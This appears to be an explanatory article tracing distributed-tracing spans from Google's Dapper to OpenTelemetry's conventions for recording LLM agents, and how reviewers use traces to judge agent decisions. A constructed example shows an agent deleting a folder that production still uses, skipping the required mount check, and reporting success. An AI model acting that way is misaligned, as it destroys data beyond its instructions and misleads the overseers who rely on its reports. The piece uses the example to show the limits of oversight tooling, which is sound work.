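# Distributed tracing spans and waterfall views in trace viewers for LLM agents

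## Where spans, trace trees and waterfalls come from

Distributed tracing is a method of recording what many programs did to answer a single request. Each program records every operation it carries out, with its start and end times. The record of one operation is called a span, and all the spans from one request make up a trace. Engineers read traces in a trace viewer, which usually draws them as a waterfall, a chart of stacked horizontal bars on a shared time axis. Each bar represents one span, and its length shows how long the operation took. Large web companies developed the method to find out why some pages were slow. Makers of tools for inspecting AI agents later adopted it, so a person who opens the record of an agent's run today will most likely see a tree of timed spans.

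An agent is a language model run in a loop. It calls tools, such as a search engine or a database, reads the results and decides what to do next. OpenTelemetry, the project that maintains the open standard for tracing, describes an example in *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). In this post, agents inspect a software framework, propose a plan for adding tracing to it and write the code, and engineers review the plan and the resulting change. The agents make many smaller choices between the plan and the change, such as which file to open or which error to take seriously, and a reviewer has to read the trace to see them.

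The reviewer has to judge whether the agent's decisions were sound, meaning reasonable given the instructions, information and options it had at the time, whatever the outcome. Suppose a customer-service agent refuses a refund because the order record lists the parcel as delivered, but the parcel came back to the warehouse that morning. The refusal was sound if the agent had no way to see the warehouse's records. If the agent had a tool for checking returns and its instructions required the check, the refusal was unsound, and would have been even if the parcel had stayed with the customer. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs to know what the agent had read, which tools it could call and what its instructions were.

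The engineers who designed the span were after something else.

### One slow search, thousands of machines

*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) uses a Google web search to illustrate the difficulty of diagnosing slow requests. A front-end server may pass one query to many hundreds of query servers, each of which searches its own piece of the index. The query may also go to systems that choose advertisements, check spelling or look for images and news. Thousands of machines may take part, and a problem on any of them can delay the page. An engineer who looks only at the total time can tell that something is wrong but learns little about the cause. Finding the cause is hard because the set of services changes from week to week, a different team maintains each one, and an unrelated application may be slowing a machine down.

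Ordinary logs don't help much with this. A log is a list of timestamped messages from one program, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* notes that these messages usually lack context, such as where the call came from. When thousands of machines write logs at once, someone has to work out which lines belong to the same search. Sigelman and colleagues describe two ways to do it. Software can infer the connections statistically from the pattern of messages, which requires a lot of data but no changes to the programs. Alternatively, the programs can tag every record with an identifier that links it to the original request. Google chose tagging, as had earlier research systems such as Pinpoint and X-Trace.

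Somebody must change the programs to add tags. Google could keep that work small because nearly all its software used the same few libraries for running threads and for sending messages between machines. The Dapper team put the tracing code (under 1,000 lines in C++) into those libraries without changing the applications. When the paper came out, Dapper had been in production for over two years, and the team estimated that nearly every production process at Google supported it.

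### How Dapper rebuilds a request

The paper's example has five servers. A user's request reaches a front end, A, which makes remote procedure calls to two middle-tier servers, B and C. In a remote procedure call, one program asks another to run a function and return the result. B answers right away. C needs work from two back ends, D and E, before it can answer A, and A then answers the user.

Dapper normally creates one span for each remote call, and the user's request gets one too, which makes five. Every span has a readable name, a start time and an end time. It also has three identifiers: a trace id, which all five spans share, a span id of its own, and a parent id, which is the span id of the operation that started it. The span without a parent id is the root. Real identifiers are 64-bit integers, long enough that two will almost never coincide by chance. With small numbers in their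 place, and with invented times, the record looks like this:

| Operation | Trace id | Span id | Parent id | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request to A | 7 | 1 | none | 0 ms | 100 ms |
| A's call to B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 ms | 30 ms |
| A's call to C | 7 | 3 | 1 | 10 ms | 90 ms |
| C's call to D | 7 | 4 | 3 | 20 ms | 40 ms |
| C's call to E | 7 | 5 | 3 | 40 ms | 80 ms |

Calls between machines carry the identifiers. When A starts work on the request, the tracing library attaches a small record, called the trace context, to the thread doing the work. The context holds the trace id, 7, and the current span id, 1. When A calls C, the library creates a span with id 3 and parent id 1, and sends the ids to C with the call. C then has its own trace context, so the span for its later call to D gets 3 as its parent id. If a program postpones work, the postponed task keeps a copy of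 its creator's trace context, which preserves the chain of parent ids.

Each server writes its own spans to a file on its local disk, and no server holds the whole tree. Background programs collect the files into a central store, where each trace is a row and each span is a column. The median collection delay was under 15 seconds. To rebuild the tree, software fetches all the spans with a given trace id, starts from the one that has no parent, and places each of the others under the span identified by its parent id. The spans can arrive in any order.

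A span for a remote call contains times from two machines, whose clocks may disagree. A records when it sent the call and when it got the reply, and C records when it received the call and when it answered. Since neither a call nor a reply can arrive before it is sent, C's part must have happened between A's two times, and Dapper's analysis tools use those times as bounds.

Programmers could add their own notes, which the paper calls annotations. An annotation could be a line of text with a time, for instance recording that the program found the answer in its cache, or a named value such as a counter. About 70% of spans had at least one annotation from a programmer. Without annotations, a span contained little beyond names, identifiers and times, because Dapper did not record the data that passed between programs. Dapper also kept only a sample of requests. The parent id records that one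 operation started another, a link Sigelman and colleagues call "causal", but no field records the reason.

### An interface that begins with cost

Dapper's users worked mostly in a web interface, which roughly 200 Google engineers opened on a typical weekday. They first chose a service, a time window and a metric, such as latency (the time a request takes). The interface then listed the patterns of calls that the service had produced, with a performance summary for each. When users picked a pattern, they saw a diagram of it, then a histogram of the metric across all traces with that pattern, beside a list of example traces from different parts of the range.

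The user saw a single trace only after clicking one of those examples. The trace appeared below a timeline, with each level of the tree drawn as a set of nested coloured rectangles that the user could collapse. Green showed time spent inside a server and blue showed time spent on the network.

This works well for finding a slow request, which sits far out in the tail of the histogram, but not for finding one that quickly returned a bad answer, because that one sits in the middle among the healthy requests. The tradeoff suited Google very well. Sigelman and colleagues report that even their most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about what was making a complicated service slow, and that the team behind one advertising system estimated that Dapper had helped improve its response times a hundredfold. The same team also caught database queries that were going to the wrong copy of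 the data. Overall, though, Sigelman and colleagues found that Dapper helped more with performance and general understanding than with finding faults.

The Dapper paper acknowledges limits even for the kind of system Dapper was built to trace. Dapper could locate the slow part of a system but could not always explain why it was slow, for example when a request had been queued behind other requests. And when a server batched work from several requests, a single request appeared responsible for all of it, because a span could belong to only one trace.

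### From Zipkin to OpenTelemetry

Google published Dapper's design, and other companies reimplemented it. Twitter's engineers built a basic version during an internal Hack Week and released it as open source in 2012, under the name Zipkin. It kept Dapper's travelling identifiers and its sampling. The trace view listed services down the left side and had a time scale along the top, a layout still familiar from current viewers. Zipkin mainly extended the design's reach, because it was free and came to cover web requests, database queries and caches. Its purpose was the same as Dapper's. Twitter's announcement, *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin*, sums up its value as "it makes Twitter faster" and compares it to Firebug, a browser tool that web developers used for timing pages.

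Uber came to the design after its first widely used tracing tool, Merckx, showed why the travelling identifiers matter. Merckx already organised its data as a tree of operations, but it had no way to pass context from one service to the next (Uber, 2017). It could record that a program had called another service, but could not follow the call any further. This limitation was tolerable while most of Uber's code sat in one large program, but became unworkable once the company had hundreds of small ones. Yuri Shkuro, one of the two engineers who took on the replacement, recalls in a book published by Packt that after the Dapper paper the job "seemed straightforward enough."

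The replacement was Jaeger, which at first used Zipkin's interface and storage format. Uber gave up both because Zipkin's model could not attach structured notes, as named values, to moments within a span, or represent a trace that is not a tree. In a tree every span has one parent, but some work has several predecessors, so Jaeger's new model let a span hold references to the other spans that led to it. The interface changed less than the model. Uber says that the first version of the new interface mostly reproduced Zipkin's features, and the default view of a trace was still a time sequence.

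By then, each tracing tool required its own code inside the customer's programs, so a company that changed suppliers had to replace one set of libraries with another. Two projects tried to fix this. OpenTracing offered a common programming interface that could work with any tracing system. Spectro Cloud's *Distributed tracing past and future* dates it to November 2015 and credits it to the company LightStep. Google's OpenCensus supplied working libraries with interchangeable exporters, so the same program could send its spans to different systems. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2018), which looks after open-source data-centre software including Jaeger, gives Zipkin and Jaeger as examples of such systems. Having two competing standards did little to solve the problem, and the projects merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry. According to OpenTelemetry, the old projects were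 archived in January 2022 and July 2023.

OpenTelemetry graduated from the CNCF, a status the foundation gives to mature projects, on May 21, 2026. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (CNCF, 2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies. Ben Sigelman, the first author of the Dapper paper, co-created OpenTelemetry. In an endorsement, Preethi CN, who directs Amazon's platform for running agents, calls OpenTelemetry "how developers see inside their agents' decisions." This is a supplier's praise, and it goes well beyond what Dapper's designers claimed for spans. OpenTelemetry's own account of its graduation is more careful, listing agents among the workloads that still need attention and calling its conventions for them "emerging."

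### What a span holds now

The current definition of a span, in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, closely resembles Dapper's. A span has a name, start and end times, its own identifier, a trace identifier (now 16 bytes long) and at most one parent. Each trace has a single root. OpenTelemetry splits Dapper's annotations into attributes, which are named values attached to the whole span, and events, which are notes with their own timestamps. A span also has a status, which stays "Unset" unless the program changes it.

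A span's name should identify a class of operations rather than an individual case. For example, "get_account" is a good name and "get_account/42" is a bad one, because the number 42 belongs in an attribute. This rule suits statistics, where an engineer wants to compare a million account look-ups. It also means that a column of span names lists only kinds of action. Anyone reading a trace for its content has to check the attributes to find which account the program looked up or what an agent typed into a search tool, and those details may not have been recorded.

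The larger addition is the span link, which OpenTelemetry provides for work that does not fit a tree. A link points from one span to another that is causally related to it but is not its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* describes several uses. When one operation processes a batch of items from many separate requests, its span can link to the span behind each item, which addresses Dapper's earlier difficulty with combined work. An operation may also start several others in parallel and gather their results in a final span that links to all of them. Links can also connect separate traces, as when a quick request starts a long job that has its own trace.

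OpenTracing, one of OpenTelemetry's predecessors, had two types of reference, child-of and follows-from. The second was for work whose result the parent does not depend on. The OpenTracing specification, in the copy that graphql-faas hosts, left relations such as batches to a future version. OpenTelemetry's links cover batches but, as Jaeger's *Terminology* notes, they have no type, only optional attributes. A tool that records agents could use links to tie a model's answer to the search results that went into it, but a programmer has to write the code that adds them. Parent pointers come from the trace context without that extra work, and most views draw those.

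### Tree, waterfall and flame graph

The simplest view is the span tree, an indented list in which each row is a span and the indentation shows its depth below the root. Grafana Labs, in *What you'll do*, advises beginners to start with the top row, which is the request, and to read everything beneath it as work the request caused.

A waterfall keeps the rows and adds time. Lightstep's *Understand distributed tracing* has the usual layout, with the spans stacked one above another and time along the horizontal axis. The left end of a bar marks when the operation started and its length is how long the operation took. Dapper's five-server request, with the invented times from the table above, comes out like this:

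```
            0                        50                       100 ms
A           ==================================================
  B              ==========
  C              ========================================
    D                 ==========
    E                           ====================
```

The waterfall shows that B did not cause the delay, that C called E only after D had answered, and that the wait for E was the longest. An engineer trying to speed up the page would check whether C could call D and E at the same time. The colour of the bars has no agreed meaning. Dapper used it to separate server time from network time, and many later viewers give each service its own colour.

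Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer, invented the flame graph to study the inside of a single program rather than a distributed request. Its data comes from a profiler, which interrupts a running program many times a second and records the call stack, meaning the function running at that instant, the function that called it, and so on back to the start. *The Flame Graph* (Gregg, 2016) describes a MySQL database that was using about 40% more processor time than expected. One minute of sampling produced 591,622 lines of text with 27,053 different stacks. The most common stack accounted for only 1.6% of the samples, and reading the output from the top was not explaining the extra processor use.

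To solve this, Gregg drew each function as a box on top of the function that called it, and merged the boxes where many samples shared the same path. The width of a box shows the share of all samples in which that function was present. The boxes run alphabetically from left to right, so that identical ones sit together and can be merged, and their colours are random warm shades that only help distinguish neighbours. In the MySQL case, the picture showed that most of the processor time went into joins, the operations that combine tables, and the eventual fix cut processor use by 40%.

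Flame graphs deliberately leave out the order of calls in time. In *Flame Graphs*, Gregg recalls first trying a time-ordered drawing and finding it too dense to read once it covered several seconds. Sampling leaves gaps in the sequence of calls anyway, so Gregg dropped the order to show the whole profile at once.

Google Chrome's developer tools later adopted the flame graph's layout but put time on the horizontal axis. Gregg calls this version a flame chart and complains that some tools label flame charts as flame graphs. Many trace viewers do this. Their "flame graph" resembles a waterfall, except that spans at the same depth can share a row.

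| View | Left to right | Top to bottom | Width of a box or bar | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span tree | Indentation for depth | One row per span, under its parent | None | Depends on the viewer |
| Waterfall | Time | One row per span, under its parent | Duration of one span | Often the service |
| Flame graph | Alphabetical order | Depth of calls, root at the bottom in the original | Total for all the calls merged into the box | Random in the original |
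| Flame chart | Time | Depth of calls | Duration of one call | Depends on the viewer |

The difference is easy to see when one operation calls another more than once. Suppose that C calls D again for 10 ms after E returns. A flame chart then has two boxes for D, with E's box between them. A flame graph merges the two calls into a single 30 ms box for D, to the left of E's because the boxes are in alphabetical order. An engineer adding up where the time went doesn't need to see the calls separately. But if C is an agent and D is a tool, the decision to call D again after reading E's answer may be what the reviewer needs to judge.

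## How tools for language models adopted the span

To answer one question, a program built on a language model may fill in a prompt template, search a collection of documents, send the model what it found and then extract a usable value from the reply. When the answer is wrong, the programmer wants to know which step went wrong. By 2023, several companies offered tools for inspecting the steps individually. Most of these tools came to record each step as a span, although not all of their makers used that word.

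### Runs, observations and spans

LangChain, the company behind a widely used framework for such programs, calls the unit a run. In the documentation for its tracing tool, LangSmith, the company tells readers who know OpenTelemetry that "you can think of a run as a span." According to LangChain's *Run (span) data format*, a run has the same basic fields as a span, and its trace identifier is the identifier of the root run. Every run also has a sort key, the "dotted order", which joins the start time and identifier of each run from the root down to itself. Sorting by this key puts each run after its parent and puts siblings in the order they started, so a viewer can print the tree without following the parent pointers.

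A run has fields for its inputs and outputs, whereas Dapper did not record the data that passed between programs. For a model call, these fields normally hold the messages sent to the model and the messages it returned, so a reviewer can see what the agent had read when it made a choice. Other fields hold the cost and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models process and suppliers charge for.

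Langfuse, another early tool, calls its unit an observation. Langfuse's *Tracing* illustrates it with a program that answers questions from documents in 4.23 seconds. Retrieving the documents takes 1.07 seconds, including a 510-millisecond search of a vector database, which finds passages close in meaning to the query. Generating the answer takes the other 3.16 seconds. Langfuse draws this as a waterfall, which shows that generation took about three times as long as retrieval. To find out whether the documents contained the answer, the reader has to open the observations.

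In 2023 Traceloop released OpenLLMetry, a set of extensions to OpenTelemetry. Gazit (2023), in *Introducing OpenLLMetry*, objected that existing tools tied customers to one supplier's library and platform, as cloud monitoring companies had done before OpenTelemetry. Gazit is Traceloop's chief executive and had a product to promote, but the complaint was fair. OpenLLMetry recorded calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, to vector databases and to frameworks such as LangChain, and exported them as ordinary OpenTelemetry spans.

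Arize's OpenInference also uses OpenTelemetry spans and marks each with the attribute `openinference.span.kind`. Openlayer, whose monitoring product accepts these spans, lists AGENT, LLM and TOOL as values. Arthur's *OpenInference vs. OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) also lists CHAIN and RETRIEVER, and describes separate spans for re-ranking, in which a program sorts retrieved documents by relevance.

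| Tool | Unit | Relation to a span | Kinds of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSmith | Run | One run is one span | chain, llm, embedding, prompt, tool, retriever, parser |
| Langfuse | Observation | One observation is one span, except that an event marks a single moment | generation (a model call), retriever, tool, event, span (anything else) |
| OpenLLMetry | Span | An ordinary OpenTelemetry span | Model calls, vector-database calls, framework steps |
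| OpenInference | Span | An ordinary OpenTelemetry span with a "kind" attribute | LLM, TOOL, AGENT, CHAIN, RETRIEVER, re-ranking |

These span kinds help a reader find the model calls in a long trace, but none of them represents a decision. A tool span records that the tool ran, while the choice to run it was made in an earlier model call, usually the one just before.

The tools also needed a rule for where a trace should end. Langfuse's rule of thumb is one trace per invocation of the system, with related traces grouped into a "session". In its example of a support chatbot, a customer asks why they were charged twice, then asks for a refund of the duplicate, then asks when the money will arrive, which makes three traces in one session. A reviewer can assess each reply separately, but to judge the refund they would probably want the first trace too, since the agent presumably looked up the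 charges there. For an agent that reviews code, Langfuse keeps the whole review in one trace because the quality of the comments depends on which files the agent read. LangSmith uses the same division but calls its sessions "threads".

### Competitors agree on a format

OpenTelemetry formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, its first task was only to agree on names for the basic facts about a model call, such as the model, the number of tokens used and the duration. The group turned to agents and tools later. OpenTelemetry says the group's first software release was a Python library that recorded calls to OpenAI's models.

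That September, a contributor with the username lmolkova proposed a larger role for the group in *Expand GenAI project to cover instrumentation libraries* (lmolkova, 2024). Competing suppliers would work on the recording code together, and official libraries would eventually cover everything OpenLLMetry did. Developers from several of those suppliers volunteered, but they also argued about who would have the right to approve changes, and one complained that the arrangement seemed "very closed source." Traceloop was willing to hand over its vocabulary, and it states in *Open-source observability for your LLM application* that its conventions "are now part of OpenTelemetry."

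Langfuse had a practical reason to adopt OpenTelemetry spans. In *OpenTelemetry (OTel) for LLM Observability*, Langfuse (2024) explained that it was maintaining "countless integrations" with models, frameworks and programming languages and still could not cover the less common ones. If everyone produced the same spans, other people would write much of the integration code. Langfuse acknowledged that many teams still preferred tools outside OpenTelemetry, very large traces caused problems, message formats leaned towards OpenAI's, and many recording libraries did not follow the conventions strictly. Four months later, Langfuse began accepting OpenTelemetry spans anyway, as Schmitz (2025) announced in *OpenTelemetry Tracing Support*.

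Agreement on conventions is still incomplete. Arthur, which built its own platform on OpenInference, argued in June 2026 that OpenTelemetry's conventions captured less detail about model calls than OpenInference's and represented retrieval less well. Greptime's description of the OpenTelemetry conventions as of May 2026 already includes a retrieval span, so the gap may be narrower than Arthur suggests.

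Developers of agent kits, the libraries that supply the loop in which an agent runs, built in tracing or gave other companies a place to attach it. Braintrust, which sells a tool for testing and monitoring language-model programs, plugs a "tracing processor" into OpenAI's Agents SDK to capture agent runs, tool calls and handoffs, in which one agent passes the work to another. Braintrust has separate code for Pydantic AI, Agno and the kits from Google and Anthropic. Langfuse hoped to avoid this kind of duplicated effort.

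Anthropic's Agent SDK runs the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as a separate process, and Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry data directly. According to Anthropic's guide to the SDK, each turn has one span, from the prompt to the response, with a child span for each model request and tool call. The tool span has its own child spans, which separate the time spent waiting for permission from the time the tool took to run. Claude's add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook can also send Anthropic's customers a tree of spans for each turn.

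On October 14, 2026, Anthropic extended OpenTelemetry tracing to agents that customers build on its Claude Platform. *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) covers agents that Anthropic hosts (Managed Agents), programs that call Claude directly through the Messages API, and programs that use Anthropic's libraries. Every agent turn, model call and tool use appears in the customer's own viewer as an OpenTelemetry trace "with latency, tokens, and IDs." The export is in public beta and works with general monitoring products such as Grafana Cloud, Honeycomb and Splunk, and with specialised ones including LangSmith, Langfuse and Braintrust. Daws (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that Anthropic added support for Databricks' MLflow in early November.

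Anthropic already had its own viewer for hosted agents. Its Japanese documentation page on session tracing, *セッショントレーシング*, describes a timeline in the company's console that shows the events of a session in order, with their content, times and token use. The new export let customers see the agents in the tools they used for everything else. A week earlier, OpenTelemetry's *OTel-Native by Design* (2026) had urged software makers to allow this, arguing that locking users into a built-in dashboard creates needless friction and that users should be free to send their data anywhere.

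### Why the span was the easy choice

A tool call closely resembles the remote calls that Dapper recorded. The agent's software sends a tool name and arguments, waits, and receives a result or an error. A call to the model is usually an actual remote call, because the model runs on the supplier's servers. The existing fields of a span therefore suit these calls. The name can identify the tool, the start and end times give the wait, and the status can record an error.

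Nesting also suited agents, because an agent may delegate part of a task to a sub-agent with its own loop of model and tool calls. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the parent agent starts a sub-agent by calling a tool, and everything the sub-agent does appears beneath that tool's span. A reader can collapse that branch or expand it to see what the sub-agent did.

OpenTelemetry already had a protocol for sending spans, and companies were already running databases to store them and viewers to display them, so little work remained. According to Docker's instructions for its own agent tool, a user can send traces to a viewer made for web services, such as Jaeger, by setting a network address and adding `--otel` to the command. Changing the address and adding a key sends the same traces to LangSmith.

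A tool call resembles a remote call, but the two happen for different reasons. In Dapper's example, C calls D because a programmer wrote that call into C's code, so an engineer can find the reason by reading the code. An agent calls a tool because a model, given its instructions and the results so far, produced text requesting the call, and the code doesn't explain why it produced that text.

The tree does not show why the agent took each step either. Greptime gives the example of a research agent whose trace has five spans in a row beneath the agent's own span: a model call, a web search, another model call, a summarising step and a final model call. Greptime wrote "Model decides to search" beside the first call in its diagram, but that note does not come from the trace. In the trace, the web search has the agent as its parent and no pointer to the model call that requested it. A reader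 has to infer the connection from the order of the spans, or from the text of the model's reply if somebody chose to record it. These spans show when the model was working and what the agent did next, so Greptime exaggerates when it says they "crack open" the black box of an agent's reasoning.

### The stated purpose of tracing

Anthropic's guide to the Agent SDK begins with what a developer needs to see when an agent is running in production: which tools it called, how long each model request took, how many tokens it used and where failures occurred. An engineer using Dapper in 2010 would have wanted much the same information, apart from the token counts.

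The list leaves out whether the agent should have called those tools, what it had read before each call, what else it could have done, whether its instructions allowed the action, and whether the final answer was right. "Failures" covers only failures that the software detected, such as a timeout or a rejected request. If an agent opens the wrong customer's record and refuses a refund because of what it reads there, the trace will contain no errors.

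The same guide mentions a log event named `tool_decision`, which records whether a tool call was allowed or denied. It does not record why the agent attempted the call.

In *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to keep agents working reliably, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that the methods companies use for ordinary services are insufficient because agents also fail through faulty reasoning, misused tools and unsafe actions. In one of their examples, a coding agent completes the build of a software project, but the program may still have bugs or lack features the user asked for. In another, an agent investigating a technical fault runs without any visible abnormality but stops before it has analyzed the fault thoroughly enough.

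The specialised tools have broader aims. LangChain's *Tracing* calls tracing "vital in diagnosing issues" inside agents. In its 2024 post, Langfuse says that operations staff watch alerts and overall performance, while engineers, data scientists and non-technical colleagues open individual traces of language-model programs and build test sets from them. The post also acknowledges that traces alone cannot establish quality. In ordinary software, an exception often reveals an error while the program is running. Langfuse expects a language model's output to be judged afterwards, through user feedback, human annotation or automated evaluation. LangSmith lets people attach such scores to a run.

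Anthropic's October announcement gives traces a larger role than its SDK guide does, advising customers to review an agent's traces and then "widen its access as it proves reliable." This is sensible if the reviewer can read what the agent read and check what it did. Times, token counts and identifiers alone are weak grounds for giving an agent more access, because it can run quickly, cheaply and without errors for months while making poor choices.

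### One trace for the agent and the services it calls

The best argument for having an agent produce spans is that one trace can then cover the whole request. A company's agent calls ordinary services, which in turn call databases and other services, and many of these already produce spans.

When an application starts an agent while one of its own spans is active, Anthropic's Agent SDK passes the trace context to the agent's process, much as Dapper passed it from A to C. The agent's turn then becomes a child of the application's span. If the agent runs a shell command whose program produces spans, those spans appear beneath the tool span. Langfuse's *LLM Observability via OpenTelemetry* describes how web frameworks and databases that already use OpenTelemetry also show up in the agent's trace with no extra configuration.

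This can change the verdict on a decision. Take the customer-service agent that refused a refund for a parcel that had come back to the warehouse, and suppose that this time it did check for returns. The tool gave it an empty list, and it refused. The combined trace might look like this (the details are invented):

```
Refund request
  Agent turn
    Model call
    Tool: check_returns              no error
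      Request to warehouse service   no error
        Database query               ERROR: timed out
    Model call
```

The agent's messages contain only the empty list and the refusal. A reviewer who knows that the parcel came back could conclude that the warehouse had not yet recorded it. The spans below the tool call show that the database request timed out and that the warehouse service then reported no returns. The agent had no way of knowing this, so on this evidence the refusal was sound and the fault lies in the service. Even a complete transcript could not have shown this, because it contains what the tool returned but not how the tool produced that result.

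A trace can include the work done by a tool's server only if every program along the way passes on the identifiers. Greptime describes how this failed with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent and the tool's server produced separate, unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry has since published conventions that let the server's span appear beneath the agent's, provided both sides pass the context along. If another company runs the server and doesn't share its spans, that branch of the trace ends at the tool call, and a reviewer who sees that the tool returned an empty list can't tell whether the result was correct.

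## Recording an agent run with the OpenTelemetry conventions

To record an agent's run as a trace, software must create a span for each step as it happens. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI (GenAI) specify which steps should have a span, how to name it and which attributes to attach. Developers still have to write the code that creates the spans or install a library that contains it.

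Recording calls to a model can be easy. Greptime shows that adding one line turns on recording for OpenAI's Python library, so that every call to the model produces a span. Recording a framework that runs the agent's whole loop takes more work. Engineers have to find places in the framework where recording code can attach, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the resulting spans, and keep the code working as the framework changes. Because each new framework takes this effort, OpenTelemetry has been trying out agents to do the work, using a program called Weaver to check the spans against the conventions.

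The spans in a trace therefore depend on where the recording code is placed. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) discusses recording at a gateway, a server through which a company routes its calls to models. Wang wrote it for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. A gateway can record the model calls that pass through it, but not planning, document searches or tools that run inside the agent's own program. A trace from a gateway alone might contain four model calls and no tool calls even if the agent had deleted a folder between them. A reviewer has to know whether the recording code would have captured a step before concluding that the agent skipped it.

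### A constructed run

In this hypothetical example, an engineer asks an agent to free 50 GB on a staging server (a machine for testing software before release) without deleting anything that production uses. The agent has tools to list the server's volumes, search the company's runbook (its operating instructions), delete a path, and check which systems have mounted a folder.

The agent first calls the model, which outputs a request to list the volumes. Given the list, the model outputs a request to search the runbook, and the search returns a page that is 14 months old. The model then outputs a request to delete the folder `/mnt/backup-old`. The agent's software deletes it in 0.04 seconds, and the model outputs a message saying the deletion succeeded. The agent never calls the checking tool, `check_mounts`, and production is still using the folder when it is deleted.

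| Span id | Parent id | Name | Start | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent cleanup` | 0 s | 88.04 s | OK |
| 2 | 1 | `chat example-model` | 0 s | 18 s | OK |
| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool list_volumes` | 18 s | 2 s | OK |
| 4 | 1 | `chat example-model` | 20 s | 22 s | OK |
| 5 | 1 | `execute_tool search_runbook` | 42 s | 28 s | OK |
| 6 | 1 | `chat example-model` | 70 s | 6 s | OK |
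| 7 | 1 | `execute_tool delete_path` | 76 s | 0.04 s | OK |
| 8 | 1 | `chat example-model` | 76.04 s | 12 s | OK |

All eight spans have the same trace id. The child spans follow one another without gaps, so their durations add up to the root span's 88.04 seconds. This agent's software sets a span's status to OK whenever the operation returns without an error, as the deletion did. The table omits the deleted folder's name because a tool's arguments are an optional attribute that somebody has to switch on.

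### The span for the agent

The root span, `invoke_agent`, covers one run of an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two versions of it. If the agent runs in the same process as the code that calls it, as LangChain and CrewAI agents do, the span's kind is "internal", and code in or around the framework creates it. If the agent runs as a remote service, as AWS Bedrock Agents do, the span's kind is "client", and the calling program creates it. A client span measures how long the caller waited. The remote agent's steps appear beneath it only if the remote service records them and shares the spans.

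Both versions take the name `invoke_agent` followed by the agent's name, if the recording code can easily get it. The conventions also give every attribute a requirement level. The main ones for agent runs and model calls are:

| Level | `invoke_agent` | `chat` |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation name, provider | Operation name, provider |
| Required when it applies or is available | Error type, agent's name, id, description and version, conversation id, requested model, data source | Error type, conversation id, requested model |
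| Recommended | Token counts, finish reasons, settings such as temperature | The same, plus the response's id and the model that produced it |
| Opt-in | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions |

The only attributes the conventions require in every case are the operation name and the provider, which is the company or service that supplies the model. The recording code may leave out the agent's version if it can't find it, and a reviewer then can't tell whether the run came before or after a change to the agent.

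The provider recorded in a trace may be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording code may have only that format to identify the provider by. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, the code should record the provider based on the best information it has. The model names and the server's address may help identify the system actually in use.

### The span for a model call

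A `chat` span covers one call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines it as a call that "generates a response or requests a tool call". In the example, the decision to delete the folder was therefore made in span 6. A reviewer who starts from the alarming name `delete_path` in span 7 has to go back one row to find that decision.

The name of the span for a model call consists of the operation and the requested model. Code that wraps the model provider's client library normally creates the span, and the span's kind is usually "client".

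Some of the recommended attributes are useful even without the recorded text. The finish reason records why the model stopped. In Greptime's sample trace, it is `tool_calls` for a call that ends in a tool request and `stop` for the call that produces the final answer. On that pattern, spans 2, 4 and 6 in the example would have `tool_calls` and span 8 would have `stop`. The response model identifies which version answered. A request for `gpt-4o`, for example, might go to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. If the same agent handles the same task well in May and badly in June, this attribute is one of the first things to compare.

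Duration is harder to interpret. According to *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026), a `chat` span should cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. If the provider's server is busy and rejects the first attempt, the span should include that attempt and the wait before the next one. The 22 seconds of span 4 could be one long answer or a short answer after several rejections, so they are poor evidence of how much the model reasoned.

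Token counts can mislead in a similar way. Model providers cache text they have recently processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and charge less for reading it again. Under the conventions, the input count should include cached tokens. OpenAI's count includes them, according to Holloran, but Anthropic's `input_tokens` covers only uncached tokens. If a model reads 41,000 tokens, 40,000 of them from the cache, code that copies Anthropic's figure will record 1,000. Holloran is concerned about cost charts, but the mistake could also lead a reviewer to think that the agent had read almost nothing before it acted.

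### Tools, searches and workflows

An `execute_tool` span covers one tool call and is usually created by the framework that runs the tool. Since version 1.41, the conventions have required the span's name to include the tool's name, so a reader can find a call to a deletion tool in a list of spans without opening each one.

If the agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the MCP library may create the span. In Greptime's example, the span is named `tools/call get-weather`, but its operation name is still `execute_tool`. If the framework has already created a span for the call, the MCP library should add its attributes to that span so that the call doesn't appear twice. Because span names vary, a reviewer who wants to see every tool call should filter by operation name.

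A `retrieval` span covers a search of stored documents, such as a query to OpenAI's vector store. It suits programs in which ordinary code always looks up documents before calling the model. In the constructed run, the model initiated the runbook search, so the search appears as a tool call. A framework could also place a `retrieval` span beneath that call. Because frameworks differ, someone checking what an agent looked up should search for both tool-call and `retrieval` spans.

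The last type, `invoke_workflow`, covers a series of steps that a programmer set in advance. The contributor who submitted it in January, wrisa (2026), says the idea came from discussion of a broader proposal for recording workflows. Greptime distinguishes workflows, which follow predetermined paths, from agents, which reason autonomously.

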